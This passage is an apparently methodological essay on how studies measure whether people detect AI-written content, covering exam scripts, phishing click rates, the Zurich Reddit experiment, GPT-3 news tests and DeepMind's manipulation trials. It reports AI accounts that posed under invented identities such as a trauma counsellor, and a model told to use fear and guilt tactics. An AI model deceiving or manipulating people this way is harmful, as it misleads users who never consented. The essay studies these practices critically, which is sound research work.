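Markers flagged 6% of the AI submissions, but Scarfe and colleagues don't report the false-alarm rate, the share of real students' submissions that were flagged. If that was also 6%, markers couldn't tell the two apart. If it was only 0.5%, their d′ was about 1. The false-alarm rate would be hard to interpret anyway, because the researchers think some real students very likely used AI.

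A marker can also suspect a script without flagging it. *Education and Training Assessment and Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for educators, suggests that academics may not report their suspicions because they can't easily verify them. An accusation is serious, so markers have good reason to flag a script only when they are confident. Markers who mistook human texts for AI as often as the German lecturers in Fiedler and Döpke's announced test (36% of the time) would have accused about 400 real students. The university could learn more by asking markers, after the grades were final, which scripts they had suspected but not flagged.

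The grades instead measure how well the answers served a student's purpose. On average, AI submissions scored a little more than five percentage points higher than student submissions, or just over half a degree classification. Only 16% of student submissions scored above the median AI grade in the same module. The final-year module was an exception, with AI grades towards the lower end, but it included only three AI essays.

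Scarfe and colleagues also report an 83.4% chance that AI submissions would outperform students. For each module, they compared the median AI grade with the median of an equally large random group of students, so the figure is not the chance that one AI script beats one student's script. AI did better almost every time in four modules and 19% of the time in the fifth, and 83.4% is roughly the average of those five results.

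The study is strong evidence that a student who pasted GPT-4's answers into these exams would probably have avoided being flagged and received a good grade. It does not show that the markers would have been unable to recognise the answers if asked to.

### Simulated phishing

Phishing emails try to trick people into opening a malicious link or giving away passwords. Organisations send their staff harmless imitations as training, and researchers use the same method to compare emails written by AI and by people. The usual measure is the click rate, the share of emails whose link the recipient opens. It measures how emails affect behaviour, but it does not show whether recipients recognised the trick, because an employee who ignores an email may be on holiday. It also does not show whether they can tell AI writing from human writing, because they are not asked to judge who wrote the email.

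*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 101 volunteers, recruited mainly through universities, who expected to receive "targeted marketing emails". The click rate was 54% when an AI system had researched and written the email, 54% when human experts had written it, 56% when people could correct the AI system's work, and 12% for an ordinary spam message.

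The three high rates clearly exceed the 12%, but with about 25 people per group, the true difference between AI and expert emails could be up to 28 points in either direction. The comparison also favoured the AI system because its emails mentioned each person's projects and interests, while the experts' emails used only broader facts such as the recipient's field. People who have signed up for marketing emails also have a reason to open them.

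Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test among 7,741 employees of a German university (*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*). A senior researcher wrote 100 personalised phishing emails, spending seven minutes on each, and an automated system based on small, locally run models wrote more than 3,000. Both used information from public web pages. Other employees received one of two generic messages.

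| Email | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised, by AI | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Personalised, by a person | 99 | 24.2% |
| Generic, by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Generic, by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |

(The paper gives 10.0% for the first row because it divides those clicks by emails sent instead of emails delivered.)

The human author's lead over the AI system is well established for these emails, since the researchers chose the 100 recipients at random from employees with public information. But the study compared one expert with small models, so it can't show how human attackers in general compare with the best AI systems. The similar rates for the generic emails are weak evidence about the effect of authorship, because one email was a password notice and the other a survey invitation.

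Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate, but the groups they compared were not matched. Personalised emails went only to people with information online, while most generic ones went to people without any. The 600 people with public information who received generic emails clicked about 6% of the time. Compared with them, personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8. Among employees with the most information online, it made little difference.

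### From clicks to real attacks

Opening a link is only one step in an attack. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), which compared AI and human emails at a university, also recorded whether people entered data on the linked page. Among the human-written emails, those that seemed to come from a supervisor drew clicks from 18.9% of recipients, nearly twice the 9.8% for those on a timely topic. But the supervisor emails were no better at obtaining data, with 4.8% entering it, compared with 5.3% for the timely emails.

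Some employees also warn others. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of a company for 15 months and gave them a button for reporting suspicious emails. Their reports were enough to detect new campaigns quickly. A message that many people click might therefore do less damage than one that fewer people click but nobody reports.

However, an attacker may need only one victim. If 100 people each have a 4% chance of clicking and decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 98%. The difference between a 4% and a 24% click rate therefore matters a great deal for a claim about how many people would click, but hardly at all for a claim about whether an attacker could get a first click somewhere in a large organisation.

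Test conditions can raise or lower the click rate. Czybik and colleagues had to brief employees a week before the first emails. They regard their rates as a lower limit, citing an experiment by Baillon and colleagues in which people clicked more often without such a warning. But Czybik's team also arranged for the emails to bypass the spam filter, which could have raised the rates. The effect was probably small, since the filter stopped only one of 3,949 emails in a separate check, though a real campaign might face other defences.

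Organisations can also refuse to take part. IBM sent a phishing email written by ChatGPT to more than 800 employees of a healthcare company, but two other organisations withdrew after seeing the test emails because they expected too many employees to fall for them. If the most worried organisations drop out, the published rates of people falling for such emails may come from better-prepared ones.

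Changes over time are even harder to interpret. The security training company Hoxhunt announced in *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* that AI had overtaken its human experts. In 2023, its users had failed 4.2% of human-written tests and 2.9% of AI-written ones. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt’s research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025) points out that the later failure rate for AI-written tests, 2.78%, was slightly below the 2023 rate. AI therefore overtook the experts because the human-written emails became less effective, at least on people Hoxhunt had trained.

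### Consent and the Reddit experiment

Telling participants about an unannounced test in advance would spoil it, so researchers have to decide who can consent on the participants' behalf. Studies so far have handled this in different ways.

| Study | What people knew beforehand | Who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Groh and colleagues, unprompted experiment | That they were in a study of media clips | Each participant |
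| Heiding and colleagues | That marketing emails would arrive | Each participant, to a partly misleading description |
| Czybik and colleagues | That a phishing exercise was coming | The university and its staff council |
| Scarfe and colleagues | Nothing | University managers |

For four months, researchers from the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change their minds. The Decoder reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and that the most successful version, which adapted its arguments to the individual user, changed people's views in 18% of cases. Neither the users nor the volunteer moderators knew about the experiment until it was over.

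In April 2025, the moderators made the experiment public and filed a complaint with the university. They objected to the lack of consent and to the identities the AI had invented. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, these included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. iAfrica reports that the researchers' instructions to the models falsely stated that users had given informed consent. According to a statement quoted in the blog post *A case for ethical and transparent research experiments*, the study also wronged the groups whose members the AI impersonated and damaged public trust in science.

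The researchers replied that a university ethics committee had approved their work and that it could help online communities defend themselves against malicious uses of AI. Engadget reports that they acknowledged the moderators saw the study as an "unwelcome intrusion". However, a university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee had called the experiment "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that its decisions were not legally binding. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

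Part of the defence is scientifically sound. The moderators pointed to an acceptable alternative, reported by Retraction Watch, in which OpenAI tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum. That method can show how persuasive an argument seems to a judge, but not whether it will change the mind of someone who has posted a sincere opinion. A secret test on a live forum comes closer to the threat the researchers wanted to study.

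But the need for secrecy doesn't justify everything the researchers did. They could have asked the moderators for permission, or asked the forum months ahead to accept an experiment at an unspecified time. The test also didn't require invented trauma. The false identities weaken the main result, a draft estimate that AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. If most human commenters were telling the truth about themselves, lying gave the AI comments an advantage unrelated to the quality of their arguments.

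The draft also states that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. This suggests that few users openly suspected AI, but some may have doubted a comment and moved on without saying so. According to a 404 Media report reposted on the forum Administrata, Reddit's automatic spam filters restricted 21 of the 34 accounts. If so, software caught most of the accounts that users apparently accepted, perhaps because of their pattern of activity rather than the content of their comments.

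Researchers can also deceive people who have agreed to join a study. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert et al., 2026), 322 people believed they were getting to know another person by text, but half were chatting with an AI system. The researchers measured how close participants felt to their partner. This design loses the natural setting of a forum but avoids experimenting on people who never agreed to take part.

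### Comparing field and laboratory results

The results of announced and unannounced tests agree most closely on which material is easier to judge. When Groh and colleagues asked people directly whether speeches were fabricated, accuracy was 58% for transcripts, 65% for audio and 74% for video with sound. The formats ranked in the same order by how well people's unprompted comments distinguished real speeches from fabricated ones. A laboratory test may therefore be a fair guide to which of two formats people will find more suspicious in daily life.

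Both kinds of study also suggest that AI can be more persuasive than the people it is compared with. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, Claude steered people more successfully than paid participants did. Its lead was modest, much smaller than the three- to sixfold advantage claimed in the Reddit draft, which used a different human comparison group and a different measure of success.

Detection rates transfer worst from announced tests to real settings. The share of fabricated videos that people called fake fell from 72% to 32% when nobody asked about authenticity, and the markers at Reading flagged far fewer AI texts than lecturers recognise in announced tests. Detection in real settings can still exceed the laboratory score, because people there sometimes have evidence that a laboratory judge lacks. For example, a teacher may know how a student usually writes, although marking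 at Reading was anonymous.

Researchers could directly measure the effect of a warning by repeating the Reading test and telling a random half of the markers that some scripts were AI-written. They would need to count flags on student-written scripts as well as AI ones, in case the warning only made markers more suspicious of every student.

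## From study results to claims about capability and risk

Results from studies with human judges often reach the public as broader claims, such as that nobody can tell AI text from human text, or that chatbots can deceive people at scale. These claims tend to leave out details of the study's design and may depend on things the study did not measure.

### The GPT-3 news test

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) describes an influential early test of news articles written by OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The researchers took the titles and subtitles of 25 articles from the website Newser. They say they chose the articles arbitrarily, and none were in the training data. They gave GPT-3 three other news articles as examples, and it wrote five versions of about 200 words for each title. Software kept the version closest in length to the human article, so nobody picked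 the most convincing one.

The researchers recruited about 80 Americans online for each of eight model sizes. Everyone saw the same 25 titles, about half with the human article and half with the AI one, and a second version of the quiz swapped which titles had which. The researchers paid each participant a flat $12 and expected the quiz to take an hour. Participants could answer "I don't know", and the researchers excluded those answers from the score.

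Participants were right 52% of the time about the largest model's articles, with a 95% interval of 49% to 54%. They scored 76% for the smallest model and 86% for a deliberately bad one, included to check that people were paying attention. In a follow-up with 12 titles and articles of about 500 words, participants also scored 52% for the largest model.

The matching and automatic selection were better than in many later studies. But the paper does not separate hits from false alarms, and its confidence interval accounts for variation between participants but not between articles. Participants' accuracy on individual articles by the largest model ranged from 12% to 61%, so a different set of 25 titles could have given a noticeably different score.

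Brown and colleagues called GPT-3's ability to write text that people find hard to distinguish from human writing "a concerning milestone", but they did not treat it as a forecast of harm. They monitored forums where people discussed misinformation and fraud, and found no successful use of language models there since the months after GPT-2's release in 2019. They concluded that the threat from low- and mid-skilled groups was not immediate. One reason to expect limited use was that a bot writing nonsense 1% of the time would still need a person to filter its posts.

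*Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of research, later cited the 52% score without most of this context, under the heading "Model-generated text is difficult to distinguish from human-generated text". The sentence below the heading correctly limits the figure to news articles, but the heading covers every kind of text and every reader.

### A government-backed report and a lab study

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review backed by many governments, contains a similar simplification. It states that after a five-minute conversation, participants mistook text by OpenAI's GPT-4o for human writing 77% of the time. The figure comes from a second experiment by Jones and Bergen, with undergraduates. The Safety Report omits that judges in this experiment called real people human 71% of the time. It also omits the persona prompt given to GPT-4o, which the researchers had adapted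 from the best-performing prompt in an earlier study.

Together, the two figures give a hit rate of 23% and a false-alarm rate of 29%, for a d′ of about −0.19. The judges could not pick out GPT-4o, so the omission does not exaggerate the result. But readers of the Safety Report cannot know that, because the same 77% would have given a d′ of about 0.9 if judges had called real people human 95% of the time.

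The press changed the claim again. The Guardian's *Deepfakes spreading and more AI companions* (2026) reported that 77% of participants misidentified "text generated by ChatGPT". That wording covers AI text in general, but the participants had judged a live conversation with a coached model.

The Safety Report handles persuasion more carefully. Its table of seven experiments has a column for the human baseline, and four of the entries are "None". In one of the other three experiments, AI text moved opinions by 21 percentage points, compared with 23 for real covert propaganda. In the other two, it moved them by 9 points on policy issues, compared with 8 for the human baseline, and by 17 points on trivia, compared with 9. Readers can see which results support a comparison with people and which show only that AI had an effect. A similar column for detection studies, with the share of human items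 that judges took for human, would have prevented the problem with the 77% figure.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's tests of its Gemini 3 Pro model in much more detail. The researchers ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, then either chatted with the model or read a set of information cards. The model had a hidden goal of moving participants towards one option. In one condition, the researchers also told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

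The cards favoured one option too, so the experiments measure what a chatbot adds to one-sided reading material. There were no human persuaders, so the results can support the claim that Gemini 3 Pro changed minds more often than cards did in several settings, but not that it is more persuasive than a person. The chats and cards also differed in length and in whether people could ask questions, so the advantage may come from conversation itself.

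The paper's other comparisons are more informative. In the policy experiments, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to use such tactics, and 8.8% did when it was not. The two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed beliefs or behaviour, so counting manipulative replies would have been a poor guide to their effect. Results in India usually differed from those in the UK and the US, which is a reason not to generalise from one country.

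### From a score to people deceived

The error rate in a detection test equals the share of AI items that fool people only if judges lean towards neither answer. A score of 54% therefore does not by itself mean that 46% of AI items fool people. In the review study by Meng and colleagues, judges scored close to 50% but judged 64% of the AI reviews to be real.

Even the correct pass rate is not enough to support a claim that people will be deceived at scale. The table lists common shortcuts and whether each one usually leads to an overestimate or an underestimate of risk.

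| Step | Shortcut | Estimate of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Treating hand-picked items as typical output | Too high for a system that runs unattended |
| Selection | Treating output from a simple prompt as the best available | Too low for a skilled attacker |
| Base rate | Applying the hit rate from an evenly split test where AI items are rare | Too low if people have learned that they are rare; otherwise unclear |
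| Suspicion | Treating judges who are looking for AI like people who have had no warning | Too low |
| Exposure | Counting every item posted as an item read | Too high |
| Behaviour | Counting everyone who misjudges an item as someone who acts on it | Too high |
| Behaviour | Assuming that AI content cannot affect people who recognise it | Too low |

Understating AI capability deserves as much attention as exaggerating it, because people can keep citing a reassuring result long after it stops being true. Testing only an old or weak model can produce such a result. In the GPT-3 paper, people identified the smallest model's news articles as AI-written about three times in four, but they were close to chance with a larger model. Weak prompts can also make a model look less capable. In the three-party conversation test, GPT-4.5 would have seemed easy to recognise without its persona prompt.

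A third common reason studies understate how often AI output passes as human is that their judges are watching for AI, as Jones and Bergen argue about their own conversation tests. Experiments with political speeches support this argument, since viewers voiced far less suspicion when nobody asked about authenticity. Still, people outside the laboratory may do better than judges in a study when they can check other information, such as a seller's history.

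Limited exposure usually makes the real-world effect of AI content smaller than study results suggest. The Safety Report notes that distributing content often costs more than producing it, and that investigations by AI companies found little sign that people widely shared content from AI-powered influence operations. Only about 1% of social media content flagged as misleading was classified as AI-generated, though the true share could be higher because this figure depends on how well platforms recognise AI content.

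In the DeepMind experiments, the model changed beliefs more consistently than behaviour. In all three subject areas, at least one version of the model made people more likely than the cards did to switch sides. But the investment task was the only one in which the model significantly increased the share of people who committed money, and that money was a bonus of about a dollar. In the supplement task, neither version significantly changed behaviour. People may be more cautious with their savings than with a small bonus, although a real fraudster could also spend weeks persuading one victim.

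The same experiments show that recognising AI does not always protect people. Participants knew they were talking to an AI system, and it influenced them anyway. The Safety Report also notes that sexual deepfakes can harm the person they depict even when every viewer knows they are fake.

A calculation with invented figures shows how little a detection score may contribute to the total. Suppose that a criminal sends a million AI-written scam messages, that 5% reach a reader, that 70% of those readers suspect nothing and that 1% of the unsuspecting readers send money. The number of victims is

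1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.01 = 350

A model whose messages nobody suspected would raise this to 500. Sending ten times as many messages of the old quality would raise it to 3,500, if filters and readers responded in the same way. Making messages cheaper to produce can therefore add more risk than making them more convincing, and a detection test does not measure cost.

The relevant figure for policy is also the increase over what would happen without AI. Meng and colleagues cite a 2023 UK government study that estimated that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping platforms were probably fake. That estimate includes reviews written by people, often for a reward. If AI reviews replaced these human-written reviews one for one and were equally convincing, fraudsters would save money but shoppers would be no worse off.

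### Current reporting proposals

Better reporting would make it easier to see which of these steps a study has tested. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for AI companies that publish tests of whether their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They developed it with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Each item in the standard has a minimum requirement and a fuller one.

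If a test includes a human baseline, meaning the score of people who take the same test as the model, STREAM requires the following:

- the number of people, their qualifications and, for full credit, how the researchers recruited them
- their scores and, for full credit, the statistical uncertainty and any differences between the human and AI versions of the test
- the time and resources they had and, for full credit, their incentives and the time they actually spent

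Under STREAM, a company without a human baseline must explain why and offer another way to interpret the score, such as thresholds from a panel of experts. The company should also report how it got the best performance out of its model, including whether it generated several answers and kept the best.

Much of the reasoning behind the human-baseline items comes from a 2025 paper by Wei and colleagues, which McCaslin and colleagues recommend for guidance on running and reporting such studies. They cite it for recurring problems such as samples with too few people and companies claiming results "above human average" without defining which humans they mean. Researchers also sometimes shorten the test for people to save money, which makes the scores harder to compare. Wei and colleagues recommend, among other things, choosing the sample size with a power calculation, which estimates how many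 people a study needs to detect a given difference, and giving people enough time and reward to do their best.

Audits suggest that such proposals are needed. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined the reports behind 101 tests of AI systems that answer questions about images. Forty-nine of the tests had a human baseline, but only one of their reports stated a time limit and only one stated the screen resolution. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports with STREAM and found that many of its details were included inconsistently and a few appeared in none of the reports.

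STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not of the study, and is designed for tests in which people and models answer the same questions. In a detection test, the human participants are judges, and the baseline is the set of human-made items. A paper could therefore report every detail STREAM lists about human participants without stating who made the human items, what those people were paid or how the researchers matched the human items to the AI items. STREAM's human-baseline criteria also do not cover the share of AI items, what judges knew about that share, separate hit and false-alarm rates, or uncertainty from the choice of items.

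Preference tests are closer to STREAM's items on human graders, which cover who the graders were, how they worked and how far they agreed. Those items omit two important details: whether the judges saw labels naming the source, and whether they could guess it without them. Low agreement among graders of a chemistry answer suggests that the marking is unreliable, but among readers of short stories it may only reflect different tastes.

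The advice on incentives needs adapting to the claim too. McCaslin and colleagues warn that poorly motivated people produce an artificially low baseline, which can overstate a model's risk. That warning applies when the claim is about what people can do. But when the claim is about shoppers who skim reviews, paying judges to examine every word could understate the risk, because the judges would read more carefully than the shoppers do.

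### A study plan for one claim

The plan below applies these points to the claim that unattended AI product reviews pass as human-written to ordinary shoppers. The numbers are suggestions, and a pilot study should check the assumptions behind them.

In the claim, "unattended" means that software posts each review exactly as the model writes it. "Ordinary shoppers" are UK adults who have bought something online in the past month and have had no warning about AI. The reviews "pass" if shoppers say they suspect AI authorship hardly more often for these reviews than for human ones.

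**Sampling.** The researchers draw 40 home and kitchen products at random from a large shopping site, then ten human reviews of each. They use only reviews that verified buyers posted before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so that the human sample contains little AI text. A current model writes ten reviews of each product from one fixed prompt. The researchers may refine the prompt beforehand on other products, since a fraudster could do the same, but they keep the first output every time, even if it is a refusal or broken text. This gives 400 reviews from each source.

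The researchers match each AI review to a human one with the same product and star rating, and the page hides all dates. They leave length and style alone because real shoppers would see those differences. In the study by Meng and colleagues, the AI reviews averaged 66 words and the human ones 36. This difference was not significant, but with 25 reviews from each source, the test could easily have missed a real difference. With 400, the researchers can also check whether the result holds among reviews of similar length.

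Each shopper reads ten reviews of one product, then chooses between the product and £15 in cash. One shopper in fifty receives what they chose. This gives shoppers a reason to read as they would when spending their own money, but no reason to look for fakes. Afterwards, they write a few words about how each review affected their choice. Two people who don't know the source of the reviews decide whether each comment suggests that software wrote the review, and a third settles disagreements. Participants agree beforehand to a study of online shopping and learn about the AI reviews at the end.

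Two groups of shoppers see different proportions of AI reviews, because people may respond differently when AI is common. Each shopper in a third group sees one crude AI review, such as one that still contains a chatbot's offer of further help. If shoppers raise no suspicion about the crude reviews either, we can conclude little about the model from their silence about the other AI reviews. Separate judges take an ordinary detection test, in which they are told that half the reviews are AI-written and earn 5p for each correct answer.

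| Group | People | Reviews each person sees |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers, AI rare | 700 | 9 human, 1 AI |
| Shoppers, AI common | 300 | 5 human, 5 AI |
| Shoppers, crude AI | 200 | 9 human, 1 crude AI |
| Judges looking for AI | 300 | 20 human, 20 AI |

**Margin and numbers.** The main result is the difference between the two sources in how often shoppers voice suspicion when AI reviews are rare. The margin is three percentage points, which the researchers register before collecting data. Only the upper side matters, because reviews that attract less suspicion than human ones also pass. Suppose that shoppers suspect 5% of reviews from either source, and that the true rate varies between reviews with a standard deviation of four points. The 700 shoppers make 700 judgements of AI reviews and 6,300 of human ones, so the standard error of the difference is about

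√(0.05 × 0.95 × (1/700 + 1/6,300) + 0.04² × (1/400 + 1/400)) ≈ 0.9 points

The study supports the claim if the upper end of the 90% interval is below three points, which requires an observed difference of no more than about 1.5 points. If there is no true difference, the study has about a 95% chance of reaching that result. The chance falls to about 79% if shoppers suspect 10% of reviews instead of 5%, so the pilot should measure that rate. The final analysis should use a mixed model with shoppers, reviews and products as random effects, which may give a slightly wider interval.

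Researchers should keep the results from judges who are looking for AI separate from the results from shoppers. If shoppers do not suspect the AI reviews but these judges can recognise them, the reviews can still be told apart from human ones, and a website could help by warning its customers. If even these judges score close to chance, a warning would mainly make people distrust genuine reviews.

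The researchers publish the registered plan, the model version and dates, every review, the rules for coding comments, all exclusions and each person's response to each review. Whether to publish the prompt is a harder decision, because fraudsters could use a tested prompt for fake reviews. STREAM's solution for sensitive details would work here. The researchers give the prompt to an independent body, which confirms in the paper that the description is accurate.

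If a person picks the reviews, the claim concerns a fraudster who chooses among outputs, and the pickers become part of the sample. The researchers could recruit 40 people, assign each one a product and pay them a bonus for every chosen review that no shopper suspects. Each picker needs ten reviews and chooses each one from ten outputs, so the model has to write 4,000 reviews instead of 400. The researchers also add 700 shoppers to the original 700 and randomly assign half of them all to see picked reviews and half to see unpicked ones. The difference between the groups measures the effect of picking. The paper also has to report how long the pickers took and include the 3,600 reviews they rejected.

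Whether the second claim matters in practice could depend on how long picking takes. If the outputs average 66 words, as in the earlier study, reading ten of them at 240 words a minute takes nearly three minutes. A person might write a 36-word review from scratch in less time, so picking could make the reviews more convincing but remove the time saving that made AI attractive to the fraudster.
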